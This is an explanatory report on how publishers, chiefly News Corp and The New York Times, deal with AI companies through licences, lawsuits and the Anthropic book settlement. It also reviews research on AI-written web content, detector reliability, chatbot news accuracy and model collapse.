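Like News Corp, The New York Times has sued some AI companies and licensed its work to others, but with different partners. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, five months before News Corp signed with OpenAI, and has since sued Perplexity and Brave. In May 2025 it licensed its articles, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon. The licence explicitly allows Amazon to train its models on this material and to show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant.

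Amazon pays the New York Times Company $20 million to $25 million a year, according to press reports. That is just under 1% of the company's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion, close to the 1.1% of revenue that News Corp may get from its two licences. AI fees are a useful addition for both companies, but both depend on other income.

The New York Times's leaders sound at least as combative as Thomson. *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies* (Katz, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, as saying that AI companies using its journalism "have to pay us". Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told a conference of news executives in June 2026 that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in response to abuses by AI companies, according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*. News Corp has spoken out, but its separate deal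 with OpenAI is an example of this fragmentation.

News Corp and The New York Times differ mainly in how they dealt with OpenAI. If News Corp has received its fee in even instalments, it had collected roughly $125 million in cash and credits by December 2026. The New York Times had received nothing from OpenAI and was paying for a large lawsuit. It spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024 alone, but it kept the chance of a much bigger award and of a ruling that would strengthen its position in every later negotiation.

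If The New York Times defeats OpenAI before 2029, News Corp can ask for more money when its own licence comes up for renewal, without having paid for the lawsuit. If OpenAI wins, it may offer News Corp less or decide, as Meta did in Australia, that it no longer needs to pay.

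## Books: the Anthropic settlement and the fair use rulings

News Corp expects a share of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic is paying to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors. Its subsidiary HarperCollins has a claim because Anthropic downloaded books from pirate libraries, and publishers own rights in many of those books. The settlement pays for the piracy, as the judge had already ruled that training Claude on the books was legal. Other American judges have reasoned differently about training, so it is hard to know how much a threat to sue over it is worth.

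### Seven million pirated copies

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), two online collections that distribute books without permission. It kept them as a permanent library and trained models on some of them. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

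The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each of Anthropic's uses of the books. He held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", because Anthropic used the books to train a model to produce different text. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He held that scanning the printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had bought each one and only replaced the paper copy with a digital one. But he held that Anthropic had no right to stock a permanent library with pirated books, even if it later trained on some of them.

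The next month Alsup let the three authors sue on behalf of everybody in the same position, which greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. The list of eligible works eventually reached 482,460. Statutory damages for that many works would have ranged from about $362 million, at the usual minimum of $750 per work, to about $72 billion, at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025.

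HarperCollins did not have to sue because the case covered publishers too. An author who signs with a publisher usually gives it the exclusive right to print and sell the book, in return for royalties. The publisher then legally owns the right to make copies, and the author is a "beneficial owner". The authors sued on behalf of a class that includes both. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that Alsup stressed the case covered "everyone who owns the specific copyright interest in play".

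A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent identifier and was registered in time with the US Copyright Office. Because of these rules and the many duplicates, the seven million downloads contained fewer than half a million qualifying works. Under the same rules, the settlement pays nothing for News Corp's newspaper articles.

Alsup has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 works, had arrived in time. Martínez-Olguín overruled all objections, including those from people who wanted to join but had never registered their books.

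In return for the money, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept their claims over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries, according to ClassAction.org's *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*. Anthropic has not bought a licence, so HarperCollins could still sue if Claude reproduced a chapter of one of its novels.

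### What a publisher gets

The payment is usually described as $3,000 a book, which is roughly right. Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 works gives $3,109. Lawyers' fees, about $100 million according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), and administrative costs of about $15 million reduce that figure. But owners who filed claims also share the money set aside for unclaimed books, because none of it goes back to Anthropic. Dividing the remaining $1,385 million by the 440,490 works claimed by April gives about $3,140.

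For most books, the author and publisher can accept a default 50/50 split of the payment. Educational books follow the split in their contracts. Self-published authors keep the full payment. If the owners of a book cannot agree, a court-appointed lawyer decides, and neither side can appeal.

The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026 and came to $2,203.56 per work for nearly 450,000 works, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*. That is about 70% of the total, because Anthropic was paying in four instalments and the last $450 million was not due until September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki. Anthropic's initial public offering in November made that money due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), so owners may receive the rest months earlier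 than expected.

Thomson told investors in February 2026 that "we and our authors" expected "our fair share of that payout", according to Capital Brief's *News Corp expects ‘large chunk’ of Anthropic’s $2.2b copyrighted books settlement* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars). News Corp will not keep the authors' half.

Without a count of HarperCollins's eligible books, an outsider can only illustrate the scale. If a publisher had 10,000 eligible titles, all of them claimed, and each brought in $3,150 split equally with the author, the publisher would receive $15.75 million.

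| | All owners ($ million) | Publisher's half ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First payment, at $2,203.56 a title | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| Remainder | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Total | 31.5 | 15.7 |

If that publisher were HarperCollins, its $15.7 million would be a one-time sum equal to about 5% of the division's fiscal 2026 EBITDA of $287 million. HarperCollins would need about 63,500 eligible titles, or 13% of the whole list, to keep $100 million, roughly what the OpenAI and Meta licences may bring News Corp every year. That is possible for one of the largest English-language publishers, but "a large chunk" could also mean considerably fewer titles.

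Bloomsbury, the British publisher of Harry Potter, reported a first payment of £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). If that was Bloomsbury's own half, the first round covered about 8,400 of its titles. HarperCollins is much bigger, but its receipt may not be proportionally bigger, because Bloomsbury publishes many academic books, and a monograph that sold 300 copies earns the same from the settlement as a bestseller.

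### HarperCollins's own price for a book

In November 2024, HarperCollins confirmed that it had agreed to let an AI company train models on some of its older non-fiction books. It did not name the company, but Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft. The fee was $5,000 per title for three years, with half going to the author. HarperCollins included a book only if its author agreed. The contract limited how much of a book's text the AI company's products could reproduce.

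Daniel Kibblesmith, a comedy writer, made the news public by posting the offer he had received for his children's book *Santa's Husband*. He called it "abominable" and turned it down, saying he would want enough money never to have to work again. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed authors having a choice but argued that half was too much for the publisher. In its view, an ordinary publishing contract does not give the publisher the right to license a book for AI training, so the publisher is acting more like an agent, and agents usually take about 15%.

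The two prices are a problem for Thomson's argument that lawsuits will teach AI companies to pay. Microsoft asked first and paid $5,000 a book, whereas Anthropic is paying about $3,100 per listed work after taking the books without asking. At HarperCollins's price, the 482,460 works would have cost $2.4 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because Microsoft could choose the books it wanted and may use them for three years, while Anthropic has to destroy its files. Still, the settlement does not look like a heavy penalty compared with the price of a licence.

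Alsup's ruling on scanning could do more to lower that price. If an AI company can legally buy a second-hand paperback for a few dollars, scan it and train on it, a $5,000 licence has to offer something more, such as clean digital text or freedom from lawsuits. Newspapers are in a slightly better position because subscribers to The Wall Street Journal's website accept a contract that can forbid copying for AI, whereas a paperback comes with no terms of use.

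### Three judges on training

Anthropic says it won on the larger question of fair use. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, called Alsup's decision a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law", according to Fortune (2026). That is a reasonable summary of the ruling, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it.

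In its annual filing, published two days after Thomson's remarks about stolen goods, News Corp told shareholders that the application of existing law to AI "continues to be unsettled and is changing rapidly". The wording is partly routine, because companies have to disclose risks in these filings, but it also describes the rulings accurately.

The earliest of these rulings, from February 2025, favoured the copyright owner. Thomson Reuters, an information company with no connection to Robert Thomson, owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to search court decisions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each decision. A start-up called Ross Intelligence trained a competing search tool on material derived from the headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in Delaware, found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying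 was not fair use.

Bibas relied on the first and fourth fair use factors, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Ross had used Westlaw's material to build a substitute for Westlaw. It had also harmed a potential market for headnotes as training data, though Thomson Reuters had not yet sold any for that purpose. Bibas pointed out that Ross's tool only found existing court decisions and was not generative.

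Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, which heard argument in December 2025. The court's rulings bind trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not in New York or California, where most of the big AI copyright cases are. Judges there do consider them.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same San Francisco court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued over Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta had also downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that he did so because these authors "made the wrong arguments". He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Because the case was not a class action, other authors can still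 sue Meta with better evidence.

The authors had argued that Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but testing never produced more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, and Alsup had rejected the same argument.

The table shows how each judge decided the four factors. "For" means that the factor favoured the AI company's claim of fair use.

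| Factor | Ross: training on headnotes | Anthropic: training on books | Anthropic: library of pirated books | Meta: training on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose of the use | Against | For | Against | For |
| 2. Nature of the work | For | Against | Against | Against |
| 3. Amount taken | For | For | Against | For |
| 4. Effect on the market | Against | For | Against | For, on the evidence given |
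| Fair use? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The second factor made little difference. It went against both winning companies because novels and other expressive books get stronger protection, and in favour of Ross, which lost, because headnotes involve little creativity. The first and fourth factors decided the cases, and both depended on whether the AI company was competing with the people it had copied. Ross clearly was, while Claude and Llama can do many things unrelated to selling a particular author's book.

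The *Ross* ruling is most useful to News Corp where Dow Jones sells information to businesses, as Westlaw does. If a start-up trained a rival to Risk & Compliance on profiles that Dow Jones wrote, its position would look much like Ross's. Dow Jones would have a harder case against the maker of a general chatbot trained on twenty years of Journal articles.

The California rulings also make News Corp's licences less useful as evidence, because Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training as harm under the fourth fair use factor. But the Second Circuit gave weight to lost licence fees in the Texaco case, so News Corp has a good reason to prefer suing in Manhattan.

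The judges also disagreed about piracy, which makes more payments like Anthropic's less certain. Alsup treated the pirated library as a wrong in itself. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with their purpose, which was training, and because the training was fair use in that case, he found that the downloading was too. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pieces of the books with other people while downloading them.

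In July 2026 he refused to let the authors take the downloading question to the appeals court before the rest of the case finished, so the Ninth Circuit will not settle the matter for now (Copyhype, 2026). Thomson's "cash-rich legal sequels" would therefore depend partly on which judge heard them. They would also need similar facts, but AI companies have usually obtained news articles by crawling websites rather than from pirate libraries.

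### Market dilution, or slop as a legal argument

Chhabria thought the authors had missed their best argument, that Meta's product could "flood the market with similar works", which lawyers call market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce huge numbers of new ones at almost no cost. Even if none of them copies a sentence, they compete for the same readers, and human novelists may sell fewer books. Chhabria said the authors had barely raised the point and had offered no useful evidence for it.

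Dilution is the closest that copyright law comes to the complaint about slop. It concerns the quantity of cheaply produced material that a model makes possible, and the copyright owner doesn't have to find an infringing sentence in that material. The usual accusation against an AI company is that it has copied a work and is giving people the copy.

An invented example shows what an author would have to prove. Readers buy 10,000 crime novels a month, spread evenly over 50 novelists, so each sells 200. A company trains a model on all their books, and people use it to publish hundreds of cheap crime novels, which take 20% of the sales. Each novelist now sells 160. But a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might also have written passable crime novels. If those novels would have taken 15% of the sales, each novelist would still have sold only 170. Each novelist therefore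 lost 10 sales a month because of the copying and the other 30 to competition that copyright does not forbid.

That difference is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what the other model would have done. Novelists could still offer useful evidence, such as falling sales in the genres with the most AI-written books, or experiments comparing models trained with and without their work.

Judges disagree about whether dilution counts at all. Alsup likened the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, and held that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because a teacher cannot give one person the means to produce countless competing books. The US Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in a May 2025 report, while acknowledging that it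 was uncharted territory. The main legal objection is that the fourth factor has traditionally concerned harm from copying an author's expression, and a new crime novel with its own plot and wording may copy none of it. The reply is that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the use, and the company did copy the novels to build the model that competes with them.

A News Corp lawyer arguing dilution would probably have to describe AI articles more favourably than Thomson, the company's chief executive, does. If AI writing is as bad as slop, readers should easily prefer The Wall Street Journal, and the Journal would lose few sales to it. Dilution is most damaging when AI output is good enough to replace the original, or when there is so much of it that readers cannot find anything else.

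### Why news may be a harder case than novels

Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* reports experts' view that news organisations suing over training must prove one of two things, both difficult: that chatbots use their prose and not just their facts, or that training is diluting the market for journalism made by people.

Crime novels compete with each other for years, so a model trained on last year's novels can write a new one that competes with them today. News loses much of its value within days, and an AI product can compete with the day's news only by retrieving current articles to base its answers on, which is known as grounding. Grounding raises a separate legal question from training.

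A second problem is that copyright doesn't protect facts. Someone who reads a novel mostly wants the author's expression, which copyright does protect, but someone who looks up when a bridge closed mostly wants the date. If an AI article with the same date takes that reader away, the newspaper loses money, but much of the loss comes from competition that copyright allows. The newspaper would have to separate this loss from losses caused by the use of its writing, and from those caused by social media and falling demand for print.

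News is also more exposed than novels because readers are often less attached to a particular writer. Chhabria doubted that AI-written biographies of Lyndon Johnson would hurt Robert Caro's famous account, but expected them to hurt lesser-known biographies. A routine report of a company's quarterly profits is even less distinctive than a minor biography, so readers may readily accept a substitute. However, such a report also contains little expression for copyright to protect.

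News Corp's strongest dilution claims would therefore probably concern writing that stays useful and offers more than fresh facts, such as reviews, recipes, travel guides, personal finance advice and perhaps opinion columns. A model trained on thousands of Journal articles about choosing a mortgage can write another one without looking anything up. These articles resemble the books in *Kadrey* more than the report on the bridge does.

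The case most likely to test this for newspapers is the Manhattan suit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, over the use of millions of articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the publishers' main copyright claims continue. OpenAI and Microsoft have since asked him to rule for them without a trial.

The publishers also say OpenAI has made their case harder to prove. In July 2026, according to Copyhype, they asked the court to punish it for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and deleting evidence. If a judge accepted that OpenAI had destroyed evidence on purpose, the court could tell a jury to assume the missing material was unfavourable to the company. That might help the newspapers show what OpenAI copied, but it would help less with proving dilution, which depends mainly on evidence of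 what readers stopped buying and why.

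## Would AI answers be slop without professional journalism?

AI answers about current events would get worse if every news organisation withdrew its articles, because somebody has to find out what happened before a model can repeat it. Thomson's remark about a "slimy sea of AI slop" is right to that extent, but he was talking about News Corp's own journalists, and there is much weaker evidence that AI companies need them in particular. The web contains a lot of machine writing, but Google and the chatbots already select mostly human-written articles from it, and other publishers report many of the same facts.

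### What counts as slop

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) start with the Oxford definition of slop as material made with a language model that people often consider "low-quality or inaccurate". They asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics, computing and philosophy what makes a text slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven false claims and seven repetition. Others complained about muddled organisation or too little information for the length.

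A text can therefore be slop without containing anything false. Suppose the invented newspaper reports that the Calder Bridge has closed, and a website then publishes 1,500 machine-written words on "everything you need to know" about it, padded with the history of bridges, to earn money from advertisements. The page is slop even if every sentence is true. Somebody who falsely posts that saboteurs have blown up the bridge is spreading misinformation, and may have typed it by hand. If the newspaper's reporter uses a model to turn a table of diverted bus routes into a paragraph and then checks every route, the paragraph is neither slop nor misinformation, though software that detects AI writing may still flag it.

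Even careful readers disagree about which texts are slop. Three professional copy-editors judged the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers. Shaib and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two editors agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The editors called 36% of articles slop on average, and two people applying the label at random at that rate would agree 54% of the time. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when one label is rarer than the other, but a second measure that allows for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed much more about which passages had problems.

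Nobody can yet measure how much of the slop Thomson describes exists, because there is no reliable test for it. Researchers instead count AI-written text, which includes useful text, such as a checked list of bus routes, as well as slop, such as a padded history of bridges.

### How much of the web is AI-written

About 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI companies use for training. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

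Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled English pages from the same archive a month earlier for the Pew Research Center and put the share at only 10%. Comparing only English pages makes the disagreement larger, because Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for those pages.

Part of the gap exists because the teams counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, about 42% of the archive. If the same share of English pages was left out, and none of those pages contained AI writing, their English figure would fall to about 19%.

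Some of the rest probably comes from how they treated detector errors. Pew reported the share of pages flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for both missed AI pages and false flags. If a share *p* of pages contain AI writing, and a detector misses a fraction *m* of those pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, it will flag a share *q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, so *f* is roughly 0.01. If the detector missed nothing, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of about 9%. If it missed 30% of AI-written pages, the true share would be about 13%.

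Both figures include old pages, and the share is higher among new ones. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite counted new articles and found that the mainly AI-generated share has stayed near half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

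That plateau is compatible with faster growth of AI content across the whole web. AI-written articles still accumulate when their share of new articles is flat, and articles are only one kind of page. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for whole sites generated mostly by AI and found that many belong to plumbers, clinics and other small businesses.

Some of the sites they found fit the word slop well. One group of 18 shared an advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

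Newspapers use AI too. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a summer's worth of articles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). The table compares the six counts.

| Source | Sample | Detector and its errors | Share AI-written, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
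| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, with a correction for errors | 24% of pages, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Open Pangram; about 1% false positives | 10% of pages, July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages in the Internet Archive, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram 3 | About 35% of new sites, mid-2025 |
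| Axios (Graphite's count) | 55,400 English articles and lists, 2020 to March 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About half of new articles |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites, 2020–2026 | Binoculars on 15 pages a site; 0.12% false positives, but misses many sites made with the newest models | 20.9% of sites first archived in early 2026 (sites mostly made by AI) |
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers, summer 2025 | Pangram; 0.08% false positives in an outside test | 9.1% of articles |

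The cheaper detectors are becoming less effective. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to language models, and newer models write less predictably. In September 2026 He and Govindan built 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial website builder, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Their figure of 20.9% is therefore a minimum.

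An AI detector's result for a single document is less trustworthy than its count over thousands. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a French journal article that openly included passages by ChatGPT. The detector Pangram rated the document 93% human, and some of ChatGPT's passages were among those it most confidently labelled as human. Much writing also mixes human and AI work. UTS (2026) quotes Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA, describing the relationship between people and AI as "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy".

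Thomson's word "drowning" also implies that the AI text is bad. Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples of the web to test whether false statements became more common as AI writing spread. They found no significant relationship (a correlation of −0.19, with a *p*-value of 0.27). With only 33 months to compare, the test could easily have missed a small effect, but it doesn't support the idea that the web is filling up with falsehoods. They did find that AI-written sites resembled one another more in content than other sites did and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment, so the web seems to be getting more uniform and more cheerful.

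The evidence from newspapers is less reassuring. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because small local papers used it far more than big ones and may also have fewer editors to check articles. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells Pangram, so they have an interest in showing that its labels are meaningful. Still, the large gap suggests that newspaper articles aren't always careful human work.

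### What people see

AI-written pages can't overwhelm readers who never open them, and AI writing is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages on those sites, compared with 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites, which include the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. The figure for government and university pages was about 6%. The Pew Research Center points out that Common Crawl archives only pages that anyone can open, so these counts also leave out much subscriber journalism.

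Google filters out more AI-generated articles. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* collected results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and classed 14% of the articles as AI-generated, and 7% of those ranked first. In Graphite's own test, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, so by the formula above the true figure may be nearer 10% than 14%. The share is lower than the half of new articles that are AI-generated partly because Google also ranks articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite advises companies on getting traffic from search, so it may gain from telling clients that cheap AI articles don't work.

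Microsoft's Bing was less selective. He and Govindan sent it 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and for 44% of them, at least one of the first ten results came from a site made mostly by AI. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others. How-to questions are very different from news, though, and news was among the subjects with the least AI writing in Graphite's data.

Chatbots that search the web also cite some machine-written pages. Graphite put the share at 18% for both ChatGPT and Perplexity. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found a similar share using a different method. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and Pangram flagged about 16% of the cited pages as machine-written. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

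So about five in six of the sources are human-written, although the companies behind these chatbots have licences with only some publishers. If News Corp's articles were removed from the index, the next-best source would probably be another human-written article, as long as other publishers stayed. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to forbid AI crawlers. If most reputable sites did so and AI companies complied, a larger share of the remaining material would be bad.

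### Wrong answers from good sources

The figure publishers quote most often is that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. It comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In 31% of the answers the attribution was missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major errors of fact, including invented details and out-of-date information. According to the EBU, Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing.

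The assistants made many of their mistakes while drawing on professional reporting, so these numbers are weaker support for Thomson than they seem. The broadcasters let the assistants read their sites during the test, and the questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. A licence gives an AI company the right to use an article, and perhaps a cleaner copy of it, but doesn't make the model summarise it correctly.

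The test is also getting old. The assistants wrote their answers in May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. In the BBC's part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's first study. Yet the EBU still used the 2025 figures when it called for new AI rules in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

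Chatbots did better in a newer test. The American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. Every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

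A chatbot can correct a story like the one about the monastery only because somebody established who fired the shells, which supports the argument that AI answers generally need reporting. The search summaries did poorly even though they can draw on much the same web as chatbots, which suggests that product design matters too.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested models on false claims and faked images circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles about the claims. These models either didn't find the articles or didn't use them properly. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes three other audits, which found that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, sometimes making conspiracy theories seem respectable.

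None of these tests removed the journalism to see how the answers changed. An experimenter could do that by asking the same model the same questions twice, once with a publisher's articles in the index and once without. Research on blocking crawlers has focused more on how it affects publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), for instance, uses daily estimates of visits to study how a site's traffic changes after it changes its policy on AI bots.

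### Training with and without professional text

In 2024, Javier de la Rosa of the National Library of Norway and colleagues trained Norwegian language models on different mixtures of text, some of which included copyrighted books and newspapers, and compared the models on a range of tasks. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse.

This is good evidence that professional non-fiction is useful for training, and the researchers suggested that such results could help set payments to authors. It is weaker evidence for News Corp, because Norwegian has few speakers and its newspapers and books make up a large part of the good text available. An English-language model can learn from many more publishers, as well as from scientific papers, court decisions and Wikipedia. The experiment also measured the value of newspapers as a group,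 so it can't show what a model would lose without one company's titles.

Researchers have also studied what happens when models learn from other models' output. Rare subjects can disappear. Suppose 1% of human articles are about bridges, and a model trained on them writes 100 new articles with the same mix of subjects. The chance that none is about a bridge is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a second model trained only on those 100 articles learns nothing about bridges, and neither does a third trained only on the second's output. Errors also accumulate, because each model copies the mistakes of the one before and adds its own.

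Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, a second on the first's output, and so on. When they started one chain with a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept a random tenth of the original human text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

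Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the same year why keeping human data helps so much. They used linear regression, a simple statistical model, to compare replacement, where each generation learns only from the previous one's output, with accumulation, where new output is added to the existing data and the human data is kept. If the first model's error is 1 unit, the error after *n* generations of replacement is *n*. With accumulation, it is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is 10 under replacement and at most 1.55 under accumulation, although human data makes up only a tenth of the total by then. They found the same pattern in experiments with small language models.

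On the real web, AI text seems to add to human text more than replace it. AI companies still have the human text they collected before 2022, and people are still writing. Dolezal and colleagues nevertheless consider model collapse a practical concern because so much new text now comes from AI. They add that the later stages of training are less exposed, because companies mostly use purpose-made data for them. They also say it is unclear whether collapse happens when many different models train on one another's output.

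Old human text can keep a model fluent, but it contains nothing about new events. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point to Axios, asking what will fuel the models "if we stop creating knowledge that is independent of these models". Journalists produce that kind of knowledge, but so do scientists, courts, statistical offices and product reviewers, and the research on model collapse gives no reason to prefer one group over another.

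### Needing journalism and needing News Corp

An AI company could depend heavily on journalism but very little on News Corp. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers 90% of news questions correctly when it can use every publisher, 89% without News Corp, and 50% without any news organisation. Journalism as a whole then adds 40 percentage points, but News Corp can threaten to remove only one. This gives publishers a reason to bargain together, since the accuracy they can threaten to remove grows much faster than the number of publishers involved.

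The size of News Corp's share depends on how many others cover the same facts. If each of ten other outlets independently has a 30% chance of reporting an event, the chance that none of them does is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%. For a central bank's interest rate decision, that chance is practically zero, because the bank publishes the decision itself and news agencies such as the Associated Press send it out within seconds. Public broadcasters in Britain and Australia, where News Corp also has newspapers, cover most large events without charging readers.

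Exclusive reporting is harder to replace. In the Calder Bridge example, the council might have announced the closure a month later, and it might never have released the engineers' findings. Until the announcement, no agency or official document could have replaced the article. The Wall Street Journal publishes such reporting, and an AI product for investors would be noticeably worse if it reported a company's accounting problems a day late.

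Even then, an AI company may not need a licence from the newspaper that broke the story. Other outlets soon report what it found, and a chatbot can take the facts from any of them. The first newspaper pays for its reporter's three weeks of work, and everybody else gets the result for very little. If nobody pays for the first report, there will eventually be nothing to repeat. That is a serious argument for supporting original reporting, through licences or otherwise, and it is better than Thomson's. But it applies equally to a local paper with one good reporter, and it doesn't mean that any single AI company's answers will turn to slop if it refuses to pay News Corp.

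Brave's apparent growth after it stopped crawling News Corp's sites is consistent with this. But nobody has published how accurate its customers' answers were before and after, so some answers may have got worse without the customers noticing or minding.

Thomson's list also included data, where News Corp may be harder to replace. A bank that checks clients against sanctions lists needs complete and current records, which it can't assemble from a few news stories. But Dow Jones has competitors in this business, including Moody's and the London Stock Exchange Group.

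### News Corp's own AI writing

News Corp also produces AI-written text itself. In 2023 Michael Miller, who runs its Australian business, told a conference that four staff were using generative AI to publish about 3,000 local stories a week on subjects such as weather, fuel prices and traffic. The company said journalists oversaw the work. If the four did nothing else in a 38-hour week, they had about three minutes for each story.

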